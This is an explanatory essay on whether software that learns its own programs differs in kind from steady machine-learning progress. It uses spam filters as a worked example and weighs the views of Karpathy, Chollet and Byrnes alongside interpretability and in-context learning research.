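# Would software that learns its own programs differ in kind from steady progress in machine learning?

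## How programs are made, and what a difference in kind could mean

A computer program is a procedure precise enough for a machine to carry out. For most of the history of computing, people wrote programs line by line. In machine learning, a person supplies examples and a measure of success, and a training process produces a learned program, usually in the form of a large collection of numbers. Some newer systems generate many candidate programs and keep the best, and a few alter parts of themselves.

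Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, disagree about what to make of this. Past rates of progress may be a poor guide to future ones if the way software is made has changed in kind, but they may serve well enough if learning is just one more technique in a field that has absorbed many. Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "in kind", which covers several separate claims. A simple example, the spam filter, helps to distinguish them.

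### One spam filter, made four ways

Most people who try to block junk email start by writing rules, as the programmer Paul Graham did. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) recalls that a rule that looked for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the good mail. He then spent about six months adding rules, but the last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch, and each time he made the filter stricter, it blocked more good mail.

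SpamAssassin, a popular open-source filter, gives each such rule a score and blocks a message when the scores of the matching rules add up to more than a threshold. Basto-Fernandes, Yevseyeva and colleagues (2014) report in *An automatic generation of textual pattern rules for digital content filters proposal* that administrators mostly write the rules and set the scores by hand, through trial and error, and must keep revising them because spammers change their methods. In *Detecting Spam with Genetic Regular Expressions*, Conrad (2007) describes one failure, in which a letter from a supposed fund manager matched the rules for "the total sum" and "no risk" but scored below the threshold and reached an employee's inbox. In this kind of filter, a person specifies every rule and score, and the program only applies them.

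Graham's second attempt started from mail that he had already sorted, about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. His program counted how often each word occurred in each pile and turned the counts into a probability. If a word occurs b times in B spam messages and g times in G good ones, the probability that a message containing it is spam comes out as

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

The factor of 2 deliberately biases the program towards letting mail through. For example, a word with 200 occurrences in the spam and 10 in the good mail gets 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91. When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities, p, are furthest from 0.5. It multiplies the p values together, then divides that product by the sum of the same product and the product of the (1 − p) values. Two words at 0.97 and 0.99 give a combined probability of 0.9997, and the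 program treats any message above 0.9 as spam.

Graham supplied the sorted mail, the formula and a few constants that he chose by trial and error. The machine calculated the word probabilities, some of which surprised him. For example, "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. By his own count, the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spams in his own mail and blocked no good messages. Nobody has to write a new rule when spammers misspell a giveaway word, because the new spelling enters the counts with the next batch of sorted mail.

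Counting words is about the simplest form of training. Most learned programs of current interest are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually set the weights by gradient descent. The training program runs some examples through the network and measures how wrong the outputs are. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, moves every weight a little in the helpful direction, and repeats with more examples. For a spam filter, the person would supply the sorted mail, the layout of the network and the measure of error, and the machine would find the weights. *Spam Filter Analysis* (Garcia, Hoepman and van Nieuwenhuizen, 2004) already listed neural networks among the available filtering techniques.

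A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to techniques applied after the initial training, including letting models use more computing power while they produce an answer. Using more computing power for the initial training also still helps.

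In program search, the third way, the machine generates whole candidate programs and keeps those that score best on a test. Conrad, who ran the mail gateways of a company with 12,000 employees, tried this on scams that promise a fortune in return for an advance fee. He wanted regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text, and he used a genetic algorithm to look for them. The algorithm made its first patterns out of lines of real scam mail. It discarded any pattern that matched legitimate mail and scored the rest with a bonus for brevity:

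score = spam lines matched × (1 + (200 − length) / 200)

A 100-character pattern that matches five lines scores 7.5, while a 300-character pattern that matches the same five scores 2.5. In each round, the algorithm kept the top third, spliced these survivors together to make offspring, and randomly deleted parts of some offspring. Over ten rounds, which took 208 seconds of computing, the best score rose from 5.64 to 50.58.

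Conrad had set the raw material, the breeding rules and the scoring method, and the machine found a pattern that nobody had typed. Its obvious weakness is that it blocks any line with the word "Lottery" followed by a space, because none of the legitimate mail in his sample used the word. He also scored the patterns on the same spam that had supplied their parts, so the score of 50.58 measures fit to that sample and is weak evidence of how the pattern would do on next month's mail.

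Genetic algorithms splice and delete code blindly, but in much recent program search an LLM writes the new candidates. The system in *DiSciPLE* (2025) gives an LLM two parent programs and asks for a child that draws on both. *Evolving Towards Better Codes* (2026) describes a search for error-correcting codes in which a language model proposes programs and each program's score depends only on what a separate evaluator computes. The LLM's weights stay fixed during the search. *EvoSignal* (2026) places two well-known systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in the same family of methods, which improve code through repeated automatic evaluation.

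In the fourth way, the system also revises its own learning procedure. The spam example here has to be partly invented. Suppose Graham gives the system his constants and formula as well as his mail. The system changes how many words it weighs, replaces the formula, or rewrites the part of its code that proposes such changes. After each change, it trains a new filter and tests it on mail the system has not used. If the revised procedure produces better filters, the system keeps it and uses it to look for the next revision. The person now specifies a starting procedure, a final test and a budget, and the machine finds both a filter and a better way of finding filters.

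Parts of this appear in simpler work. Conrad proposed, as further study, starting evolution from single characters so that the search would not depend on building blocks he had chosen. Andrej Karpathy mentions in his essay *Software 2.0* that image recognition researchers had begun to search over the layout of networks as well as their weights. Both fall short because a person still designs the search procedure. Retraining the LLM on its own best proposals, so that it proposes better ones, would come closer.

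A single program can combine these methods. Graham's learned filter contained constants that he had picked by hand. People wrote the SpamAssassin rules, but Basto-Fernandes and colleagues used evolutionary search to set the rules' scores. Any distinction between "written" and "learned" software therefore has to be made for each part of a program.

### Tests, and narrow against general competence

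To compare filters, researchers need a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, built one from 2,893 messages, of which 481 were spam. They trained each learning filter on nine tenths of the mail, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing. The hand-made keyword patterns in Outlook 2000 caught 53% of the spam, and 88% of the messages they blocked were spam. A word-probability classifier similar to Graham's caught 82%, and 99% of the messages it blocked were spam.

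Keeping test mail separate from training mail is important. In *SPAM Detection*, Meli and Kominkova Oplatkova report 100% accuracy for an evolved filter, but 280 of the 312 legitimate messages in their test came from the training collection. The result therefore doesn't show whether the filter learned what spam looks like or just fits the mail it trained on.

The scoring rule matters at least as much. Androutsopoulos and colleagues also computed a cost ratio, in which 1 is as good as having no filter, higher is better, and λ is the number of missed spams that one wrongly blocked message is worth:

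cost ratio = all spam / (λ × good messages blocked + spam missed)

One of their filters caught 74% of the spam, and 99% of what it blocked was spam. With λ at 9, it scored 2.99, clearly better than no filter. With λ at 999, a sensible value if blocked mail is permanently deleted, the same filter with the same errors scored 0.12, far worse than no filter. The difference comes from roughly four good messages that it blocked.

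All of these filters are narrow. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which proposes levels of AGI, calls a system narrow if it handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks" and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls a system general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks or if people can adapt it to do so. Language models meet this second definition, but self-driving cars do not. The second definition is looser because a system that its developers can adapt to new tasks cannot necessarily learn them by itself.

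Morris and colleagues also rate breadth separately from skill. In 2023 they rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but, on most tasks, only about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Their ratings of language models are long out of date, but the distinction is still useful because a rising score on one task is evidence about skill at that task, and treating it as evidence about breadth requires further argument.

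### Four questions inside one phrase

Someone who calls learned software different in kind might mean that the artefact, the production process, the ability, or the rate of progress is new. A single system can be new in some of these ways but not others.

Conrad's search produced a line of text that he turned into a SpamAssassin rule, which an administrator could read and use alongside the hand-written ones. The process was new, but the rule was of a familiar kind. A neural network differs from hand-written rules in both process and result, since nobody typed its weights and, as Karpathy concedes, it is very hard to tell how a large network works. Neither fact settles whether a program has a new ability, because a filter that blocks lottery letters does something filters already did, however it was made.

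Morris and colleagues argue that any definition of AGI should rest on what a system can do and leave open how it does it. By that standard, a new way of making programs matters only once the programs do something new. They make one concession to people who care about process by treating learning a new skill as an ability in its own right, and one that generality requires.

The rate of progress is separate from both the artefact and the process, as two invented cases show. Suppose a mail company's hand-written rules catch 90% of spam one year, 91% the next and 92% the year after. It then replaces the rules with a neural network, which catches 93% the following year and 94% the year after that. The artefact and the process have changed completely, but the score has kept rising by one percentage point a year. Now suppose a rival has used the same classifier for years but has trained it only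 on English mail, although half of its customers' spam is in other languages. One week an engineer adds mail in those languages to the training data, and the share of spam caught rises from 55% to 95%, even though the method has not changed.

Real filters come close to both cases. Katirai (1999), in *Filtering Junk E-Mail*, a student project, evolved a filter program and compared it with the standard word-probability classifier. Precision was comparable and the evolved program caught slightly less spam, so a new process brought no jump. Katirai recommended a larger study to test whether the difference was significant. Word-probability filtering itself comes close to the opposite case, a jump without a new process. Graham told an interviewer for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, that the idea was not new in 2002. Earlier versions had worked badly, and he was reporting that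 it could be done well. In Conrad's own run, the best score also leapt from 9.93 to 25.72 between the third and fourth rounds, while the algorithm went on splicing and deleting as before.

Whether a curve is smooth or jumps is therefore only weak evidence of whether the underlying method has changed. A jump may also come from the way performance is measured, as with the filter whose score fell from 2.99 to 0.12 without any change to its code.

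### Three positions

Some argue that learned software is already a change in kind. People have stopped writing the decisive part of many programs and instead supply goals and data, which Karpathy considers a new way of programming rather than another tool.

A second camp holds that the decisive break is still to come. Its members attribute today's systems' scores to vast training and think general intelligence will need a different ability, learning unfamiliar tasks from little experience. The AI researcher François Chollet has made this ability the core of his definition of intelligence.

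The third camp expects new methods to continue the existing trend. New methods tend to start out weak and improve in many small steps, so even a real change in how people make software should appear as continued progress on existing measures.

Karpathy's claim is mainly about what is produced and how, Chollet's is about ability, and the third camp's is about the rate of progress, so all three could be right at once. They conflict when used to make forecasts, because each forecast depends on facts that the others dispute. The third camp's case is stronger if the major changes in computing's past were long overlaps of old and new, and stronger still if measured trends have seldom jumped by many years' worth of earlier progress. Much also depends on what program search and self-revising systems have achieved so far, particularly on whether one improvement makes the next easier to find. Chollet's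 camp has more at stake than the others in whether high scores on many narrow tasks reflect a single general ability, and whether the systems that earn them can cope with a task unlike any they were built for.

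## The view that learned software is already a change in kind

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later directed artificial intelligence at Tesla, argued for this view in *Software 2.0* in November 2017. He has since extended the argument to prompts and added a claim about which tasks machines will take over.

### Data as source code

In ordinary programming, which Karpathy calls Software 1.0, a person writes source code in a language such as Python. For many languages, a compiler then translates the source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. In Karpathy's analogy with machine learning, the dataset and a rough design for the network are the source code, training is the compilation, and the finished weights are the binary.

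He also describes training as a search through the space of all possible programs. A programmer who writes code picks a single point in that space. Someone who trains a network marks off a region by choosing the network's design, then uses gradient descent to search it for a program that meets the goal. The search is efficient because the region is continuous. A slight change to a weight changes the output slightly, so the training program can calculate which way to move, whereas a random change to one character of a Python file usually breaks it.

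Fixing learned software usually means changing its training data rather than its code. When a rule-based spam filter keeps blocking invoices, a programmer writes an exception. The owner of a learned filter instead adds a few hundred invoices to its examples of good mail and retrains it. Karpathy expected software teams to split accordingly, with many people collecting and cleaning data and a few maintaining the training code.

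He expected the method to spread because for many real problems it is much easier to collect examples of the right behaviour than to write instructions for it. Developers had already adopted it for speech recognition, translation and the game of Go. He also cited work in which a neural network replaced part of a database, ran up to 70% faster than the conventional component and used about a tenth of the memory.

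Learned programs have unusual engineering properties too. An engineer who needs a network to run twice as fast can remove half of its channels, retrain it and accept slightly worse results, which is rarely possible with hand-written code. Engineers can also join two separately trained networks and train the pair together, so that each adjusts to the other. Karpathy also listed constant running time as a benefit, because one pass through a network takes the same amount of arithmetic whatever the input. But the total running time of language models that write out long chains of reasoning varies, because they make more passes on some questions than on others.

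Karpathy gave a first-hand example of the transition in a June 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*. Tesla's driver-assistance system began with a lot of hand-written C++ and some networks that recognised images. As the networks grew, his team deleted C++ code, including the code that combined images from different cameras and times, and moved its functions into the networks. He gave no figures for how much code they deleted.

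### Prompts as programs

That talk was mainly about a further step, which Karpathy calls Software 3.0. Earlier networks each did one fixed job, such as sorting images into categories, but the prompt determines what a large language model (LLM) does. Karpathy therefore counts the prompt as a program, usually written in English. To decide whether a piece of text is positive or negative, in his example, a programmer can write Python, train a network on labelled texts, or prompt an LLM with a few labelled examples. A spam filter built by prompting would need only a paragraph describing unwanted mail, with no training run.

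In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) describes MenuGen, an app he built that read the dishes in a photograph of a menu and generated a picture of each. He then saw someone give a menu photograph to Google's Gemini and ask it to add pictures. Gemini returned the same menu with the dishes drawn onto it, and he concluded that his app should not exist. He also says that no earlier code could turn messy documents into an organised wiki, as LLMs now do. The wiki claim is about what software can do, and it needs separate evidence from the claim that a prompt is a new kind of source code.

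In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy used the scheme to predict which tasks software will automate. He wrote that Software 1.0 automates what people can specify and Software 2.0 automates what they can verify. A task counts as verifiable if a system can start it afresh, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score for each. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions well, because a computer can check an answer or run a test. Work that depends on strategy or common sense mostly does not, so a model has to learn it by imitation or by generalising from other training. Karpathy uses this difference to explain why LLMs are much better at some tasks than others.

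By 2026 he had added the choices of AI companies, which build more training environments for valuable work such as coding. As an example of a remaining gap, he describes a person who wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Leading models might recommend walking because the car wash is close.

The rule seems useful, but it leaves much of the difficulty in verification. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, warned in a response that verification might be harder than training the models. Conrad's evolved spam pattern, which blocks the word "Lottery", shows the problem on a small scale, because a pattern can pass a simple test without doing the intended job well.

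### Whether trained networks contain procedures

Every network is a program in the weak sense that its weights and some arithmetic determine an output for each input, but a table that lists every answer is also a program in that sense. Karpathy's comparison is more interesting if training finds compact procedures that also work on inputs outside the training data. Researchers have looked for such procedures by studying the computations inside trained networks.

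Neel Nanda and colleagues did so in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 100 + 50 makes 37, because the count starts again at 113. They trained the network on only a fraction of the possible pairs. It memorised those first, and much later began to add the others correctly.

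When the researchers examined the weights, they found trigonometry. For two inputs a and b, the network works roughly as follows:

1. It represents each number as an angle around a circle, by computing cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that sets how many times the circle goes round.
2. It combines these values to get the angle of the sum, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
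3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other c, so the network chooses the c with the highest total.

In the last step, the network adds up scores from several values of k. With a single k, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores about 0.998. But different wrong answers come close for each k, so the right answer's total is much higher than any other.

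To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the components at those few values of k, which ruined the network's answers. Removing the rest did little harm. Nobody had given the network any trigonometry, so training found a general method from examples alone, which is what Karpathy's comparison with programming requires.

The network was tiny, and its task has a neat mathematical solution. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, made of units that each respond to something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6. They traced which units influenced which others, and tested some of these links by suppressing or boosting units in the real model.

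The researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is in the low nineties. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had apparently learned to add and to explain addition from different patterns in its training.

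This is decent evidence that large models also contain procedures that nobody wrote. It doesn't show how much of their behaviour works this way. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the stand-in leaves out some of what the model does. Addition is also a task where one would expect a clean procedure. Judging whether a letter is a scam may instead depend on thousands of small associations that no short procedure could replace.

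### Learning from the prompt, or looking something up

The idea of prompts as programs relies on in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. For example, a model shown several customer messages, each labelled with a made-up code, might return the right code for a new message. Researchers disagree about whether the model has learned anything in such a case or has only recognised a task it already knew.

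In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that training produces the ability to learn in context but that the in-context learning itself is not gradient descent. Karpathy was less sure, and described research in which a network received pairs of numbers lying on a line and had to continue the pattern. Researchers who inspected the weights saw similarities to gradient descent, and he recalled that they had also built by hand a network that performs gradient descent.

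A small example shows how fixed weights could do this. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line y = 2x. Start by guessing a slope s of 0 and improve it with the rule

new s = s + 0.1 × the sum of x(y − sx) over the pairs

The errors are 2 and 4, so the sum is 1×2 + 2×4 = 10 and the slope moves to 1. Repeating the rule gives 1.5, then 1.75, halving the distance to 2 each time. If each layer of a network performs one such step, the slope exists only in the numbers that pass between layers, and the weights never change. Karpathy thinks LLMs may do something like this, but says nobody really knows.

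Sewon Min and colleagues found evidence for the look-up account in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They gave language models prompts with labelled examples, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy on many classification tasks barely fell. A model learning the task from the labels should have done much worse, so the examples seem mainly to have indicated the sort of task and the form the answer should take.

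Jerry Wei and colleagues complicated this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), where they reversed the labels so that praise counted as negative and complaints as positive. Small models largely ignored the reversal, but the largest increasingly followed it, even though it contradicted what their training suggested about those words. Together, the two experiments suggest that models both rely on their training and learn from the prompt, and that larger models can learn more from it.

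François Chollet takes roughly the view that a prompt only retrieves a procedure the LLM has already stored. If so, writing a prompt is closer to calling a function from a library than to writing a new program. Even when a model does learn from a prompt, Karpathy stresses that what it learns does not pass into its weights, so it starts the next conversation without it. He compares the weights to a hazy recollection of the training text and the prompt to working memory. Patel estimates that Llama 3, an LLM from Meta, kept about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, but holds about 320 kilobytes for each token of its prompt, some 35 million times as much.

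### Objections

People still write the learning algorithm, choose the objective and design the network. Within weeks of Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0*, Boykis (2017) objected that anyone who learned everything this requires would already be a developer, or close to it. Karpathy had largely granted the point in an early wording of the essay, where he wrote that the new kind of software would not replace the old because training and running a network take a lot of ordinary code. He could add that people write compilers too, and nobody credits a compiler's author with every program it compiles. That seems a fair answer about the weights, but it is weaker for the process as a whole, because the person who sets the objective decides a great deal about what the program will do.

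Boykis also distrusted programs that nobody can read, and argued that the best way to understand software is to see its source code. Karpathy did not dispute the difficulty. He expected many users to have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. The difficulty of understanding learned software is a serious objection to relying on it, but it also supports the view that the software itself is different in kind, since ordinary code forces that choice less often.

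A harder problem for Karpathy is that learned programs are old. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned from play in the 1950s, and the word-counting filters described earlier were learned programs too. Karpathy's best reply is that learning used to supply a few numbers inside a program that people had written, and now supplies most of the program. The Tesla case fits this description. But this is a change in extent, built up over decades, so a reader who reserves "difference in kind" for something without precedent has good reason not to use the term here.

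Others dislike the label "Software 2.0". Version numbers imply that each release makes the last one obsolete. In *Karpathy*, a commentary on the talk, Trencseni (2025) objects that 2.0 has not replaced 1.0 and that the branding irritates engineers. Dogan Ulus replied to the original essay under the title "Neural networks are NOT the universal solution", according to cs-giung's *Neural networks are Software 2.0*. Karpathy's essay is narrower than its title suggests, though, because its short-term prediction covers only areas where repeated evaluation takes few resources and the procedure is hard to design by hand.

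The label has also led to testable predictions, with mixed results. In 2017 Karpathy asked whether there was room for a learned-software counterpart to GitHub, the main site for sharing source code. By 2025 he could name Hugging Face, where developers share models. His prediction that programmers would mostly curate data has been less accurate. LLMs now write large amounts of the same kind of source code that programmers wrote before, which people can read and compilers can compile.

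### What follows for the pace of progress

None of this implies that abilities will rise suddenly, and neither did the hypothetical mail company's switch to a neural network. Karpathy ends his 2017 essay by saying that AGI will certainly be written in Software 2.0, but he gives no date.

Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy put AGI at least a decade away in his October 2025 interview with Patel. In the opening exchange, however, Karpathy applies the decade to agents that could work like an employee or an intern. He lists what current agents lack, including the ability to remember what someone has told them and to operate a computer properly. He calls the figure an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. According to Patel's summary of the episode, Karpathy also expects AGI to blend into roughly two and a half centuries of 2% economic growth. So the person most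 associated with the idea that software has changed in kind was then forecasting no break in the economic trend.

Karpathy's opinion of current systems then changed quickly. Alberto (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, collects his statements. In October he called the output of coding models "slop" and preferred simple autocomplete for his own work. On 26 December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He later told the Sequoia audience that the newest models had begun to produce long stretches of code that he no longer needed to correct, and called this "a stark transition". People still instructed these networks through prompts, so by his account their usefulness jumped within an existing paradigm, years after it began. One programmer's experience is weak evidence about the field, and he has had a professional stake in the question since May 2026, when he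 joined Anthropic to work on using Claude to speed up the initial training of new models.

In his latest statement, from October 2026, he makes stronger claims about AI's abilities but still gives no date for AGI. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he said that the most advanced systems can finish some tasks in weeks that would have taken very experienced professionals years. He added that most professionals see only a modest benefit, while a small group experiences "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

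Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, has moved further and now expects superintelligence by 2030, having thought earlier in the year that it was most of a decade away. He argues that progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to AI research, which would then speed up everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies to similar forecasts that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. Tadepalli finds it plausible, though not settled, that progress in other fields will have to wait for data that is slow to collect. Karpathy's rule about verification gives some support to both, since quick automatic scores are common in AI research but scarce in much other work.

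## The view that general intelligence needs a new kind of capability

A company that can score a task automatically can usually train a model to do it better, then repeat the process with another task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that no list of skills built up this way amounts to general intelligence, which he sees as the ability to learn tasks that neither a system nor its developers have met before. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, made a related argument in 2025. On that basis, he expects a new kind of learning algorithm to overtake today's systems with very little warning.

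### Buying skill

Chollet's main historical example is chess. In the 1970s, many researchers expected a strong chess machine to need planning, memory and several kinds of learning, because people use all of these when they play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves. Its builders had learned how to make a chess program, but neither the program nor that knowledge was useful for anything except similar board games.

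Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it and can probably learn many other things. People understandably expected the same of a machine that played well, but the inference fails because a machine can get its skill in other ways. Chollet describes two, and calls both of them "buying" performance.

One way is to build in knowledge, which he calls priors. If an engineer solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program will pass, but all the intelligence was the engineer's. The other way is to add data. For example, a program could store a good move for each of many situations in a video game, then handle a new situation by playing the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited examples, this crude method could play any video game extremely well, but it would be no better at anything else.

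His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the team game Dota 2. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for players well below champion level to find ways to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

In the transition Karpathy describes, Tesla's engineers deleted hand-written code and trained networks to do the same work. This changed both the product and the process, but on Chollet's account it only replaced one way of obtaining skill with another and did not make the system any better at coping with something new.

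### Intelligence as a ratio

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. He distinguishes the learner, such as a training algorithm, from the "skill program" it produces, such as a trained network. Even when the program is highly skilled, he attributes the intelligence to the process that made it.

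For a single task, his formula comes down to

contribution = value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Value is how much people care about the task, and skill is the level reached. The other three terms all depend on the length of programs. Write H(S) for the length of S, the shortest program that does the task well enough, and H(S | X) for the length of the shortest program that produces S when it gets X for free. Then:

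- priors = (H(S) − H(S | the learner before training)) / H(S), the share of the solution that the learner already has
- experience = the relevant information that is new to the learner at each training step, added up and divided by H(S)
- generalisation difficulty = H(S | the simplest program that fits the training examples, and the learner before training) / H(S), the share of the solution that is still missing after both

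Generalisation difficulty, the least familiar of the three, is high when the shortest summary of past examples leaves out a lot that the learner will need later. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

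Two invented spam filters, A and B, show how the ratio works. Each learns to catch 90% of a new kind of scam letter. The shortest program that could do this is 1,000 bits long. Both filters start with 200 bits of useful knowledge, so priors are 0.2. Even with that knowledge, the simplest rule that fits the training letters is 600 bits short of a full solution, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. Filter A learns the task from 400 bits of relevant information. Filter B needs the same facts repeated many times, and the formula counts a fact again whenever the learner failed to absorb it, so B's total is 2,200 bits.

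A: 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.9

B: 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.2 + 2.2) = 0.225

A benchmark that records only the catch rate would rank the filters equal, but by this measure A is four times as intelligent on the task. Suppose an engineer writes nearly all of the solution into a third filter, C, so that its priors are 0.9. That leaves very little for C to work out, so its generalisation difficulty and experience might each be 0.05.

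C: 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.05) = 0.047

C needs the least training of the three and gets by far the lowest score.

The full formula averages such contributions over a chosen range of tasks. It weights each successful course of training by its probability, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets roughly half the credit.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program for a task. Chollet suggests using approximations. For practical comparisons, he recommends choosing systems with similar prior knowledge and tasks they can all learn, then seeing which system reaches a fixed level of skill with the least experience. It is hard to compare a person this way with a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Chollet designed his own benchmark, ARC, to avoid this problem by using coloured-grid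 puzzles meant to require only ideas such as objects and counting, which he thinks people are born with.

The formula also leaves out computing power. A machine that tried every possible program until one fitted a handful of examples would use little built-in knowledge and little experience, so it could score very well. In 2019 Chollet mentioned computing, time and energy as resources that others might want to add. He now treats them as central and describes brute-force search as a shortcut that avoids the need for intelligence. It seems right to measure something people care about, but doing so changes the definition.

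The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a more basic doubt. One speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet could accept this, since he offers his definition as a useful guide for research and doesn't claim it is the only correct one.

Forecasters should take the doubt more seriously. Filter B is a poor learner, but it catches just as much spam as A. In the same way, a system that learns slowly from enormous amounts of data could still do most valuable work, if that work stays close to the data. Chollet's argument implies a limit on such a system only if the world keeps producing situations that nobody has data for. He thinks it does, and cites driving, which a network could not learn by plain imitation even from 30 million training situations. How much of the economy resembles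 driving is an empirical question that the definition can't settle.

### Joining intuition to program search

Chollet makes his more recent case for what to build in his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*. He distinguishes two ways of forming an abstraction. A person who sees many beetles groups them by how similar they look, and can then judge at a glance whether a new one is likely to bite. A programmer who notices that two functions have exactly the same structure writes one general function to replace both. Neural networks are good at the first kind of abstraction, which Chollet links to perception and intuition. He thinks they are very bad at the second, which he links to reasoning and planning.

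Sorting is one of his examples. A network can learn to sort five numbers, but it needs a huge amount of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained to sort ten. A few lines of Python sort a list of any length. Recognising handwritten digits is the reverse case. Without machine learning, a programmer might write thousands of lines of code and get 90% of the digits right, while a network does better with much less work.

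Chollet wants to combine the two by adding program search, which can work from a couple of examples. The obstacle is the number of possible programs. If each step of a program can be any of 20 operations, there are 3.2 million programs with five steps and about 10 trillion with ten. Programmers avoid this problem because they know from experience which few approaches are worth trying, and he expects a trained network to guide a search in the same way. If it could narrow the choice at every step to the three most promising operations, only 59,049 ten-step programs would remain. He also wants systems to save useful pieces of code in a shared library, so that no system has to solve the same problem twice.

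Chollet's account of what current networks cannot do is less convincing. Besides describing prompts as retrieval, he argues in *Deep Learning with Python* that language models cannot combine stored procedures into new ones, and that a network trained on addition only interpolates between examples it has seen. But the clock-adding network that Nanda and colleagues analysed had learned an exact method. Chollet can fairly reply that the clock has a fixed size and that the method would not extend to longer numbers. Even so, the result contradicts the general claim that training cannot produce an exact procedure.

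Chollet has also made a large concession. In 2024, developers began building systems that search through lines of reasoning, or adjust some of their own weights, while they work on a problem. Chollet calls this test-time adaptation, and he credits one such system, OpenAI's o3, with the first signs of real "fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, though he considered it very inefficient. So by his own account, the missing capability has begun to appear in a system built by extending a language model.

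That history is a problem for many similar arguments. Sarah Constantin also argued in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (2017) that human-level AI would need conceptual breakthroughs beyond the deep learning of the time. Such arguments may well be right that something is missing, but they give little guidance on how big the missing piece is or whether engineers will have to start again to supply it.

### The cortex as evidence

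Byrnes thinks LLMs will never reach superintelligence, by which he means the ability to figure things out much better and faster than people in almost every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a different algorithm, one that resembles the human brain's learning method.

Byrnes's evidence starts with the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from experience. Nobody knows how it works. There are dozens of competing theories about what the layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. He takes this as proof that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

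Readers who doubt Byrnes's picture of the cortex can apply the argument to the whole brain. Its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to specify the rest of the body. Chollet makes a similar point when he argues that evolution passes on information too slowly for people to be born with much specifically human knowledge. He thinks the small amount of inherited knowledge makes fast learning possible, while Byrnes mainly emphasizes the learning algorithm.

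Byrnes also stresses that a single brain design can learn every trade. A person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot in a few hours, with no change to the brain's design. He contrasts this with how people imagine teaching an LLM to run a restaurant, which is by collecting emails and files from successful owners or building a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. Human owners don't need either, and for many jobs the data may not exist.

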